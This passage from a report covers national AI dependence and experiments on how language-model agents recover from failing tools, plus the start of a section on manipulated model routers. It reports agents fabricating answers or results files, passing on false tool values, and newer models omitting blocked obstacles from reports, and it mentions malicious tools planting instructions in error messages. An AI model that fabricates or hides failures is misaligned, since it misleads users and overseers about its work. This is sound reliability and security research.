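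Customers need years to leave, though, and a threat has to work only once before they do. Woodward and Rogoyski argue similarly about export controls on AI. They accept that the controls may eventually fail because software spreads, but argue that a country still suffers if it loses access to the best models for a year. In the model above, each use of leverage encourages other ports to buy fallbacks, which weakens the next threat. A government that expects to need its leverage later should therefore use it sparingly, but it has less reason to hold back if it expects its customers to leave anyway.

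### Open-weight models as an exit

The easiest way to avoid depending on a provider is probably to use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer can't switch off a copy that is already running on someone else's computers. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and how much that matters depends on the task. A port can presumably schedule cranes well enough with last year's model. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that much routine cyber defense, such as sorting through activity logs, doesn't need the best models either.

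The gap matters more against an opponent who has the best model. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on cyberattack tasks. It completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In another test, on 41 recent flaws in browser software, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so for about 20. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could do less with them. Even so, a country that has to defend itself with an open-weight model may face attackers with a better one.

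Open weights also leave other dependencies in place. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized processors to run Kimi K3, and a user who rents them from a foreign cloud company depends on that company instead. Developers may also stop releasing their best models. The United States has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models, so both a country's main service and its fallback could depend on US government decisions. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and own enough computers to run them, which they estimate would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

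### Self-sufficiency or managed interdependence

A country could go further and build everything at home, but Woodward and Rogoyski consider this unrealistic for the most capable models in any state except the United States and China. The cost of the final training run for such models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. About 70% of the national AI projects in the Center for a New American Security's index have a foreign partner, usually American.

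Even a wealthy country would depend on others for chips. Marciniak follows the supply chain company by company. The Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures many of the processors, and three companies supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Some chips require as many as 500 specialized chemicals, and a shortage of even a cheap one can stop production. Data centers also need electricity, for which European industry pays roughly twice as much as American industry. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models competition between two states, each trying to expand its own supply of processors, electricity, water, data and skilled staff and to damage the other's. The model is a diagram of causes and effects that does not estimate the size of each effect, so it can be used to identify points of pressure but not to rank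 them. It includes physical attacks, and the paper mentions Iran's targeting of data centers with drones.

Moving the dependence to chips can still be worthwhile. A hosted model stops working as soon as its provider withdraws it, but processors that a country already owns keep running even if the supplier refuses to sell more. The harm grows slowly as the equipment ages and rivals buy better machines, which leaves time to negotiate or find another source. However, a data center that runs on imported electricity remains exposed to a sudden cut-off.

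Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, argue for a middle course that they call managed interdependence. They treat a country's openness to foreign AI as a number *O* between 0 (self-sufficiency) and 1 (full openness). Openness brings benefits that grow ever more slowly, *g* ln(1 + *kO*), and a cost of exposure that grows steadily, *cO*. (They write *c* as the product of the marginal exposure cost and the country's sensitivity to risk.) With a weight α on sovereignty and 1 − α on the benefits of openness, the best level is where one more step of openness adds as much benefit as cost:

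*O* = (1 − α)*g*/*c* − 1/*k*

With α = 0.5, *g* = 1, *k* = 4 and an exposure cost *c* of 0.8, the best level of openness is about 0.38. If a cut-off elsewhere convinces the country that its exposure cost is twice as high, the best level falls to about 0.06, close to self-sufficiency, so the use of leverage drives customers away.

Singh and Sengupta conclude that neither full openness nor self-sufficiency is often best. Their equation alone doesn't establish this, because the answer depends on numbers that nobody has measured. In the example, full openness is best if the exposure cost, *c*, is 0.4 or less, and self-sufficiency is best if it is 2 or more. The equation also treats *c* as fixed, however much a country spends on its own computers and models. Yet the port's fallback cut its exposure by more than two-thirds. If a national fallback lowered *c* from 0.8 to 0.5, the best level of openness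 would rise from 0.38 to 0.75, so domestic capacity can be a reason to buy more from abroad.

Singh and Sengupta similarly advise India to keep importing chips and tools and taking part in international research, while running sensitive public services on computers inside the country, writing exit terms into contracts and maintaining domestic fallbacks for critical work. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend having at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, plus an open-weight model, and regularly testing the switch between them for security-critical work.

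Supporters of self-sufficiency can fairly reply that managed interdependence relies on promises from the party that holds the leverage. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate standing guarantees of access, but they concede that these guarantees are never fully credible. A tested fallback is the most reliable part of the middle course because it doesn't depend on anyone's promise. But for work that needs the best models, no country outside the United States and China can currently build an equal fallback, so a negotiated guarantee may be the only protection available.

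## Experiments: how agents behave when tools fail

A fallback is useful only if the AI system switches to it when the main service fails. In ordinary software, a programmer decides in advance when to switch. An agent built on a language model usually chooses its own next step after a failed call, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what it does.

### Fault injection

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of AI agents that work in teams, notes that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for on a live system. Researchers therefore cause failures on purpose, a method known as fault injection. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the method's use on live systems to Netflix, whose engineers broke parts of their own service to check that the rest kept working.

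Experiments on agents usually place a layer of software between the agent and its tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes one called MCP-Injector. It reads each tool call, determines whether to inject a fault, forwards the call to the real server, alters the answer if a fault is due, and records what happened. It can replace characters at random, swap words or turn text into a number. The agent and the server need no changes, and reusing a random seed reproduces the same schedule of faults. Researchers run the same tasks with and without the faults and compare the results.

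Agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice, so part of any difference between two runs is due to chance. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. Comparing one faulty run with one clean run would therefore show a difference in over a third of tasks even if the fault had no effect.

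*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, August 2025), an early test of this kind, gave agents 830 questions about databases and a library of 4,450 functions to search. Each question could be solved with either one function or a separate chain of two or more. The software could disable the first function an agent tried, so the agent had to find the other solution. Every model, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did worse when functions failed. Larger models answered more questions overall but still lost accuracy, and backup plans failed more often when the agent had more irrelevant functions to choose from. The models tested are now several generations old.

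A cruder design makes tool calls fail at random. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) rejected 10% or 30% of the calls that Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, made while filling gaps in a course timetable. Even the 10% rate noticeably lowered the model's scores, especially on harder timetables. But one task may have five random failures and another none, so it is hard to work out what the agent should have done in each case.

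### ToolMaze

Zhu and colleagues designed their benchmark, ToolMaze, to avoid this problem by controlling where each failure happens and which workarounds exist. They made 400 tasks from its 270 simulated tools. Each task has one version with working tools and four with a failure, one for each combination of explicit or silent and transient or permanent. There are 2,000 test cases in total.

The tasks come in four levels of 100 each. At the first level, each task is a single chain of five to seven steps with no alternatives, so the right response to a permanent failure is to stop and report it. At the second, at least one step has a substitute. At the third, a whole sequence of tools can replace another sequence. The fourth combines several such choices in tasks that average 11 steps. Zhu and colleagues linked the tools together before having a language model write the user's request, which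 let them list every valid solution in advance. The failure affects whichever alternative the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

Another language model wrote the false values for the silent failures, with instructions to make them detectable by common sense alone. A tool might confirm a booking without giving a booking number, report ten items next to an empty list, or return Tokyo's weather when asked about Beijing. Real stale data, such as last month's exchange rate, are often much harder to spot because they look normal.

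Zhu and colleagues report three measures:

- **Task success** is the share of tasks the agent completes, or correctly abandons where no route is left.
- **Recovery rate** is the share of encountered failures that the agent handles properly by retrying, switching or stopping, whether or not it then completes the rest of the task.
- **Recovery cost** measures wasted calls. For a successful run, it is 1 − (fewest calls needed ÷ calls made), counted from the failure onward. An agent that takes eight calls where four would do has a cost of 0.5. A failed run costs 1.

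Success rates are easier to interpret than recovery costs, which can make weak agents look better than they are because a run that never reaches the failure counts as zero. Under permanent explicit failures, for example, Qwen3.5-397B completed fewer tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (19% against 27%) but had a lower average recovery cost (0.58 against 0.72).

When its tools worked, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks, the best result of the nine models. The table shows its success rate when tools failed, both with a standard prompt and with a prompt that warned it about the failures.

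| Failure | Standard prompt | Prompt with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | 49% | 76% |
| Explicit, permanent | 27% | 40% |
| Silent, transient | 6% | 28% |
| Silent, permanent | 6% | 25% |

Transient explicit failures cut Claude's success from 77% to 49%, and from 87% to 36% in the single-chain tasks, although they should be the easiest to handle because the agent only has to repeat the call. The warning reversed nearly all of this drop, so the model could evidently deal with these errors but often didn't try. DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly needed the warning, as its success fell only from 70% to 68%. Silent failures are a more basic problem, because even after the warning, Claude completed only about a third as many tasks as it did with working tools.

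### How far a warning helps

The agent was warned that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and that other combinations of tools might work. It was told to consider whether each answer was coherent, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete a necessary step. The warning helped every model, though by very different amounts. The last two columns here are averages over the four kinds of failure.

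| Model | Working tools | Failures, standard prompt | Failures, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 26% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 31% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 22% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 31% | 41% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 27% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42% | 17% | 22% |

Of these models, Claude did best when tools worked, but it did worst of the top five when tools failed and agents got no warning. A benchmark that used only working tools would not have shown this. The standard prompt may explain part of the gap, because it included an instruction to complete every part of the request and never mentioned stopping. Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only in runs with failures, so it isn't clear how often it would make an agent distrust a good answer. Woo and colleagues summarize other work, including Bench2Robust and Outcome Monitors, in which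 researchers tried giving the agent information about the specific failure as it happened.

With the warning, the nine models recovered on average from 81% of transient explicit failures and 38% of permanent ones, but from only 28% of transient silent failures and 18% of permanent ones. Recovery seems to improve slowly with model size. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in success when tools worked, but only 5 points in recovery. These six models are weak evidence for a trend, however, because they come from several developers and differ in much more than size.

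The researchers put a failure in every faulty run, so the scores have to be combined with a real failure rate before anyone can use them to choose a model. If a transient explicit failure occurs in a share *p* of tasks and the rest go smoothly, then under the standard prompt Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeds on 77 − 28*p* percent of tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro on about 69.8 − 1.8*p* percent. Claude completes more tasks unless *p* is above about 28%. An agent that uses one reliable payment service is probably far below that level, while one that depends on dozens of hobbyists' tool servers could be above it.

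### False values that spread

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, tracked what agents did with the false values they received. Their benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent has to search for tools as it works, and the shortest solution to each task takes five to nine calls. To block a route to a solution, the software replaces a tool the agent needs with one that returns an error, silently returns a wrong value, or does something related but different. At least one route always stays open.

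With no blocks, GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks. It solved about 30% when only one route was left, and 11.4% when that route was the longest. In a comparison of the kinds of block on four models, silent wrong values reduced performance the most for every model.

When a tool failed silently, the agents used its false value as an input to a later call in 42.2% of cases. GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, in 75.5%. The rate after explicit failures was zero, but an error message rarely fits where the next tool expects an order number, so the agents had little opportunity to make this mistake. The 42.2% is more worrying because the false values could be absurd, such as a refund status of "tuna".

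More searching wouldn't necessarily have helped. In failed runs with blocks, 71% of unproductive calls came after the agent had already found a tool that could have moved it forward. When an agent was about to give a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues told it to keep exploring, up to five times per task, but most models gained less than 5 percentage points.

*AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment. Five agent setups, built on models including DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, each faced twelve types of fault ten times. They passed about nine in ten trials in which the tool failed to run properly, but fewer than half of those in which it returned bad data.

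An agent could fail these tests because it missed the problem or because it noticed it but handled it badly. Kraishan tried to distinguish these causes in 1,920 trials with six older models: two versions each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Each faulty run contained a single fault, either a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a corrupted value. Another language model, which wasn't told whether there had been a fault, then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

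By this measure, agents noticed 91.3% of explicit failures and 58.8% of silent ones, but they also reported a problem after 26.8% of calls that had worked. If these rates held in a service where 2% of answers are corrupt, only about 4% of the problems agents reported would be real. The measure is imperfect because an agent that notices a problem without mentioning it counts as having missed it, and because the judge agreed with a human reader in only 86% of the trials they both coded.

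Three of the six models were "reasoning" versions, which work through a problem at length before they act. They noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions from the same families, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, but the results don't suggest that reasoning models are safer when tools are unreliable.

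Kraishan also added a line to the prompt asking the two Claude models to check every result. It made almost no difference: they noticed 59.6% of silent failures with it and 60.6% without it. This seems to conflict with the ToolMaze result. The results likely differ in part because the ToolMaze prompt also told agents how to respond, and because its false values were designed to be detectable. Many of Kraishan's were plausible, such as a number that was 20% too high or a list missing one entry.

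### Retrying without a diagnosis

Once an agent knows that a call has failed, it usually tries the same tool again. In ToolBench-X, a benchmark by Tian and colleagues, agents' first step after a failed call was to retry the same tool in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, and to give up in fewer than 12%. How often a model retried had little to do with how many tasks it solved.

The 1,106 tasks in ToolBench-X include tools with outdated documentation, calls that lose information on their way to the tool, tools that crash or time out, answers in an unexpected format, and sources that conflict. All the tasks remain solvable. Of twelve models, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite scored highest with 51.3%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 41.0%. On average, models did best on tasks with unexpected formats, solving 58%, and worst on those with calls that lost information,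 solving 26%. A retry can fix only some of these problems. If the software drops the date from a hotel search, for example, it will drop it again when the agent repeats the search.

Tian and colleagues tested whether agents lacked time or understanding by giving five models a second chance at a sample of 200 tasks they had failed. Ten extra rounds raised success by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a short description of what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 53.5% with extra rounds and 77.5% with the description. Most of these failures therefore came from not knowing what had gone wrong. The researchers could provide the description because they already knew both the fault and the correct answer. Outside an experiment, someone would first have to discover that the agent's answer was wrong.

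Agents can also retry too often. In Kraishan's trials, they called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the type. They usually changed something in the call, and made three identical calls in a row in fewer than 2% of trials. Changing the request is sensible for a search, but for a payment it risks a double charge if the agent also changes the reference number.

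All these experiments break the tools and leave the model working. AgentChaos, another fault-injection system, instead alters the responses from the model provider. Woo and colleagues report that these faults lowered the share of tasks solved on the first attempt by up to 50 percentage points. An agent has fewer defenses against this kind of fault. If a search fails, the model can read the error and choose another tool, but if the model's own reply never arrives, only the surrounding software can retry or switch providers. A reply that arrives cut short or altered may be worse, because the software might act on it.

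### Stopping, guessing and searching on

Two agents can get the same score but fail in different ways. In PlanBench-XL with blocked tools, GPT-5.4 ended 81% of its failed runs by stating that it couldn't find or verify the answer. Llama 3.3 70B ended 72% of its failures with a wrong value, either invented or copied from an unrelated tool, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did the same in 66%. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without making progress in 85% of its failures. All four percentages exclude formatting errors.

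Liu and colleagues count all of these as failures, which is fair on their terms because every task had a solution and the prompt said so. But for a customer, a false answer can be worse than none. Someone who learns that the agent couldn't find the status of a refund can call the shop, while someone who gets a false status may wait weeks for money that isn't coming. An agent trained to maximize this kind of score would learn to guess whenever it was stuck instead of admitting it, because only a guess has a chance of being scored as correct.

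ToolMaze rewards stopping only in the single-chain tasks with a permanent failure, and few models stopped in those tasks without being told they could. When the failure was explicit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 6% of these tasks under the standard prompt and 21% with the warning, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 9% to 60%. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a model recognizes that the data are corrupt and calls the next tool anyway. Wang and colleagues had earlier seen similar differences when they disabled every solution to a question. Some models recognized that nothing would work, while others used up all their turns.

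In the other ToolMaze tasks, an agent that stops and explains itself scores no better than one that books the wrong flight. Kraishan counts a run as recovered only if it ends in the same state as a fault-free run, so an agent that halts before a doubtful payment usually counts as having failed. Whether halting was right depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as in the earlier comparison between selling a toaster and dispensing medicine. These benchmarks don't weight errors by harm, so a wrong temperature in a message and a wrong bank transfer each count as one failed task.

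### Obstacles that agents don't report

None of the scores above come from models released since September 2026. Newer models may well recover more often, given how quickly models have improved at other work. But the ToolMaze results are a reason not to assume so, because the model that scored highest with working tools also had the largest drop when the tools failed.

Developers report more on whether newer models are honest about failures than on whether they recover from them. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that both models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

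The user is then in the same position as the traveler whose itinerary doesn't mention the failed payment. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Companies that run the same models in their own software may need to add similar instructions and test whether they work there.

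## Experiments: what makes agents recover better

Extra instructions are the easiest way to change how an agent handles failures, but they do little when the agent hasn't noticed the failure. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) told four agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Among runs with a tool fault, the share ending in a false answer fell from 17.3% to 13.7%. The instruction didn't help when a tool had silently returned only part of the data, because the agents assumed the data was complete. Researchers have therefore also tried better error messages, lists of alternative tools, automatic checks and retraining.

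### What an error message contains

When a tool fails, the software that ran it can flag the result as an error. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes the "is_error" flag, MCP has a similar one, and AWS's *Reporting an error* describes an equivalent for Amazon's Nova models. Each flag shows only that something failed, so the agent has to learn everything else about the failure from the accompanying text.

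Model Context Protocol's *Errors* distinguishes tool errors, which the model receives, from protocol errors, which only the surrounding software receives. If a server rejects a flight booking with a protocol error because the departure date is in the past, the model doesn't receive the reason and may send the same date again. According to Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, the coding program Cursor typically repeated such a call three times. The protocol's maintainers therefore decided that servers should report invalid inputs as tool errors.

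Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, deliberately caused 21 failures on ten public tool servers. Flags and error codes revealed 18 of them, while the other three looked like successes to any program that didn't read the response text. The text identified a specific cause in 19 cases and the codes in none, but neither ever stated whether it was safe to repeat the call. Mehan caused only harmless failures, mostly by calling nonexistent tools or sending invalid inputs, so the sample has no timeouts, where knowing whether a repeat is safe matters most.

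Anthropic advises tool developers to write error messages that suggest a next step, such as "Rate limit exceeded. Retry after 60 seconds." A good message after a payment timeout would also warn that the charge may have gone through.

### Where the message appears

The position of an error message can matter as much as its wording. Error messages normally appear in the part of the conversation reserved for tool results. Woo and colleagues found that after a temporary error in this position, five of six open-weight models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was the right action. When the researchers moved the error into a note in the user's turn, the same five models nearly always chose correctly. They also added a sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." With identical wording, four of the six models did better when the guidance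 was in the user's turn.

This version of the note also deleted the failed call from the conversation, which made Llama models much less likely to stop when a tool refused access. Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped in 95% of these cases with the original conversation but in only 2% after the deletion. Keeping the failed call and adding the note after it as a new user message raised the figure to 100%.

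*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to delete failed actions from an agent's history. In a simulated household, Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of tasks when its history contained no failed actions, but only 6.7% when they made up at least 40% of the history. Hard tasks probably cause both more failed actions and fewer completions, but deleting the failed actions also improved results, so keeping them in the history seems to do some harm. If the failed action was a payment, though, deleting it would remove the agent's only record that a charge might exist.

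Woo and colleagues then changed the software that runs the model to use the version that keeps the failed call. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, this raised success by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for those with 32–70 billion. On Loud/Quiet, Kraishan's set of tasks, it made no measurable difference (−1.1 and +0.5 points). The note affects only the step right after an error, while Loud/Quiet scores the final state of a long task. The software also gave no guidance about missing tools.

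The software had to infer the kind of error from its wording, and it gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A version that was given the exact kind of every fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher, even though it left its guidance in the tool result. So error flags that also include the kind of fault would probably help more than further work on where to put the guidance.

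A small test with a coding agent suggests that the note also makes agents more honest. When a data service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the note and in 7 of 12 without it. In the other 5, it wrote a results file whose contents it must have made up. But the note also copies text from a tool into the user's turn, where models give it more authority. A malicious tool could exploit this by putting instructions in its error message. Woo and colleagues raise this risk but didn't test it.

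### A memory of what worked

If an agent knows what kind of error it has, it still has to decide whether to retry or switch. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, tested this by adding failures to existing benchmarks, mainly of customer service. They put each training task into one of three scenarios:

- **Retry works.** The original tool remains available, though individual calls may fail.
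- **A switch is needed.** The software blocks one tool for the whole task, and the agent must find an equivalent.
- **Nothing works.** The software blocks every route, and the agent should stop and hand over to a person.

Without this control, an agent that always retries can look skillful because the failures happen to clear.

Each call to a tool that isn't blocked also has a 40% chance of one of nine failures. Six are explicit: timeouts, rate limits, server errors, refused credentials, garbled responses and changed input formats. The other three are silent: missing data, outdated data and numbers that are 10–25% off. Seven models each attempted ten sets of tasks, and failures lowered the score in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. Some of the smallest drops could be due to chance.

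To help agents recover, Chen and colleagues added a block of text to the prompt, which they call Bayesian Tool Memory. It contains a map of which tools can replace which, rules such as "retry at least once", and estimates of how often a task still succeeded after a given tool returned a given error. Each estimate comes from counting past successes and failures. If both counts start at one, for example, the estimate is:

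(successes + 1) ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

If an order-lookup tool timed out in eight earlier tasks and six of those tasks still succeeded, the estimated success rate is (6 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = 70%. A high estimate favors retrying, while a low one favors switching if the alternative has a better record. Retrying may not have caused the successes, since some tasks are easier than others.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks many times and strengthens the behavior that scores well. The table shows Qwen3-4B's success on 402 new retail tasks that included failures.

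| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 26.4% | 40.8% |

The original model completed 64.3% of these tasks when its tools worked, so the two methods together recovered slightly less than half of the drop caused by tool failures. The 40% failure rate is a deliberate stress test. When only 5% of calls failed, the combination raised success from 53.2% to 62.2%.

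The map and rules were the most useful part of the memory. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, success was 23.2% without memory, 24.9% with fixed estimates alone and 33.7% with the map and rules. It rose to 40.8% when the agent also updated its estimates after every task. However, the updates used the benchmark's record of whether each task had succeeded. A deployed agent often doesn't get this information, or gets it weeks later when a customer complains.

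The memory improved success by 18 to 25 points after timeouts, rate limits, server errors and garbled responses. It helped far less with outdated data (2.7 points) and made results 4.6 points worse when numbers were wrong. Its advice is mostly about what to do after an error, which is of little use if the agent hasn't noticed one.

Retrying is also safer in this benchmark than in practice. In the benchmark, a call that returns an explicit error never takes effect, so retrying it can't cause a double charge.

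### Scoring a correct stop

Chen and colleagues used the "nothing works" scenario only in training. The benchmarks they built on give credit only for completing a task, so an agent that correctly stopped would have scored zero. The training reward didn't credit correct stopping either. For an unfinished task, it was 0.3 times the share of required actions completed. An agent that completed half the actions in an impossible task could therefore earn 0.15 points whether it admitted the problem or invented a result.

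The training included no reward for stopping because such a reward could teach a model to give up too soon. In the last phase, 25% of tasks were impossible. If a correct stop earned one point, the same as a completed task, then, ignoring partial credit, a model that always stopped immediately would average 0.25 points, while one that never stopped and completed 20% of the possible tasks would average 0.15. Subtracting half a point for each needless stop would solve this particular problem, since always stopping would then average −0.125.

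As a result, the 40.8% doesn't show what the trained model does when a provider has cut it off and no alternative exists. The model handed over to people more often after training on impossible tasks (33.3% of the time, up from 23.7%), but the researchers didn't measure whether it did so in the right cases.

Other researchers have begun to score stopping directly. Kaynar and colleagues count honest failures separately from false answers. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), an agent that faces a critical tool failure passes if it reports the failure or labels the parts of its output it couldn't verify. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removes the tools a task requires and tests whether the agent decides to stop. People checked 283 of these tasks and confirmed that over 94% were impossible. Such tests also need tasks that can be completed, or an agent that always stops would get a perfect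 score.

### Checks for silent failures

An automatic check can make a silent failure explicit. For *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built software that compares each tool result with rules about what that tool normally returns. If a result breaks a rule, the software leaves it unchanged but attaches a receipt that names the problem and lists tools the agent could use. In one case, a weather tool returned a temperature as text instead of a number. The receipt, which the agent was free to ignore, identified the field and suggested calling the same tool again or a different weather tool.

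The monitor needs a description of normal results and a list of interchangeable tools in advance. It can derive the description from runs without faults, a published data format or an existing database. From 400 fault-free tasks, it derived 15,041 rules in under two seconds, for example that a price is always positive or that the flight number in an answer matches the one in the request. ToolMaze's own files provided the list of tools, but elsewhere a developer would usually have to write one.

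Panthi and Abdelfattah tested four models on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent failures. Receipts raised successful runs from 35 to 90 out of 320 (10.9% to 28.1%). All the agents already had ToolMaze's prompt warning them about faulty tools, so this gain was on top of any benefit from the warning.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the list of tools. In a separate experiment, the software attached a general warning to every result. Agents given the warning without the list did about as well as agents given no warning, but adding the list raised success by 11.4 points. A precise description of the problem worked no better than a general caution, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

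The rules caught 79.6% of ToolMaze's silent faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of good results. At those rates, if 2% of a tool's answers were corrupt, 54% of alarms would be real. The monitor caught only about 46% of faults modeled on real incidents. It caught 83% of those in structured values, such as a status or a price, but 22% of those in ordinary text. Receipts didn't improve task completion in that test, partly because agents already completed about two-thirds of the tasks despite the faults.

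Kaynar and colleagues check the agent's final answer instead. Their monitor rejects the answer if none of its main values appears in any tool result, and recalculates sums and averages where it can. A stronger model also watches the agent after an error and suggests corrections. Together, these measures raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of false ones from 17.3% to 10.8%.

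They were much less effective when a tool returned only part of the data, lowering false answers from 38.3% to 32.1%. In one run, an agent reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half the rows. The sum was correct for those rows, so recalculating it would not reveal the error.

The service may be the best place to fix this problem. In a further experiment, Kaynar and colleagues replaced partial data with an explicit statement that the data were unavailable. False answers fell from 35.2% to 16.0%, and correct answers rose from 42.0% to 60.5%. A tool that can detect that its data are incomplete should therefore return an error instead, or at least mark the data as incomplete.

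### Training on failures

Models can also learn from examples how to recover from failures. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) took records of agents using tools, inserted failures and had GPT-5 write suitable recoveries. They trained four open-weight models on more than 50,000 of the resulting examples. When a tool fails, their system also looks up the most similar case in a bank of at least 55 example failures and follows the recovery action stored with it.

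Before training, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 21.8% of failures. After training, it recovered from 48.6% without the bank and 79.8% with it. It falsely claimed success after about 19% of failures, down from 82%. These figures are probably too optimistic, because GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the answers, using guidelines that specified the expected recoveries.

Later studies found smaller gains. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) argues that recorded errors become less useful as a model learns, because it starts to make different mistakes. Its method takes failures from the model's current attempts, adds a diagnosis and has the model try several ways to recover. This raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a model before and after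 reinforcement learning on the same 191 failed tool calls. The model corrected 41.4% of them after training, up from 27.2% before.

Training in one field may not transfer well to another. Without the memory, the model that Chen and colleagues trained on retail tasks gained only 2.7 points on airline tasks. But training helped with one kind of silent failure. When numbers were wrong and both models had the memory, the trained model's success rate was 10.5 points higher than the untrained model's.

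### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Help with silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Note with guidance (Woo and colleagues) | The kind of error | None measured |
| Tool memory (Chen and colleagues) | Alternative tools and results of past tasks | Some for missing data, but harmful for wrong numbers |
| Receipts (Panthi and Abdelfattah) | Rules for normal results and alternative tools | Substantial if the value breaks a rule |
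| Answer checks (Kaynar and colleagues) | Structured tool results and a stronger model | Small for partial data |
| Retraining (Vuddanti, Chen and colleagues) | Many example failures and a model that can be retrained | Some for wrong numbers |

A known alternative is probably the most valuable of these requirements. The receipts' benefit depended on it, and it was a central part of the memory. So finding a substitute for each important tool before anything fails is useful even if the agent will choose its own response. If a tool has no substitute, the most useful information is whether a retry can work, so that the agent can stop retrying when it can't.

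None of these methods reliably catches a believable false value. The receipts come closest, but Panthi and Abdelfattah didn't test malicious tools, so important facts still need a second, independent source.

Most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models, and stronger models may gain less because they need less help. Companies that rent a closed model often can't retrain it on the failures they see. They can still write clearer error messages, list substitutes and check results, because they do these things in their own software.

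## Tests and audits: manipulated model routers and tool servers

Most of the false values in these experiments were random, or odd enough for a careful agent to notice. Someone who controls a service can choose believable false values, and behave well whenever the service is being tested. Operators of model routers and tool servers can do this, and researchers have begun to measure how often it happens.

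### Why a router can alter everything

An agent that connects directly to a model provider uses an encrypted session, which stops anyone on the network from reading or changing the traffic. If the agent uses a router, that session ends at the router, which decrypts the request and opens a second encrypted session to the provider. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, point out that the router therefore holds everything as readable text, including the user's prompt, the tool results, any passwords in them, and the tool calls that the model sends back. Both sessions are properly encrypted, so nothing warns the agent. If the router's operator changes a tool call, the agent receives a correctly formatted request and has no original to compare it with.

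Routers can also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) gives an example of a request that passes through two resellers and OpenRouter, a large commercial router, before it reaches the company that runs the model. The user chooses only the first link and can't see the others, and any link can alter the answer.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter. Of the 25 that were agents or similar interactive programs, 23 let users enter their own API key or server address.

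### An audit of 428 routers

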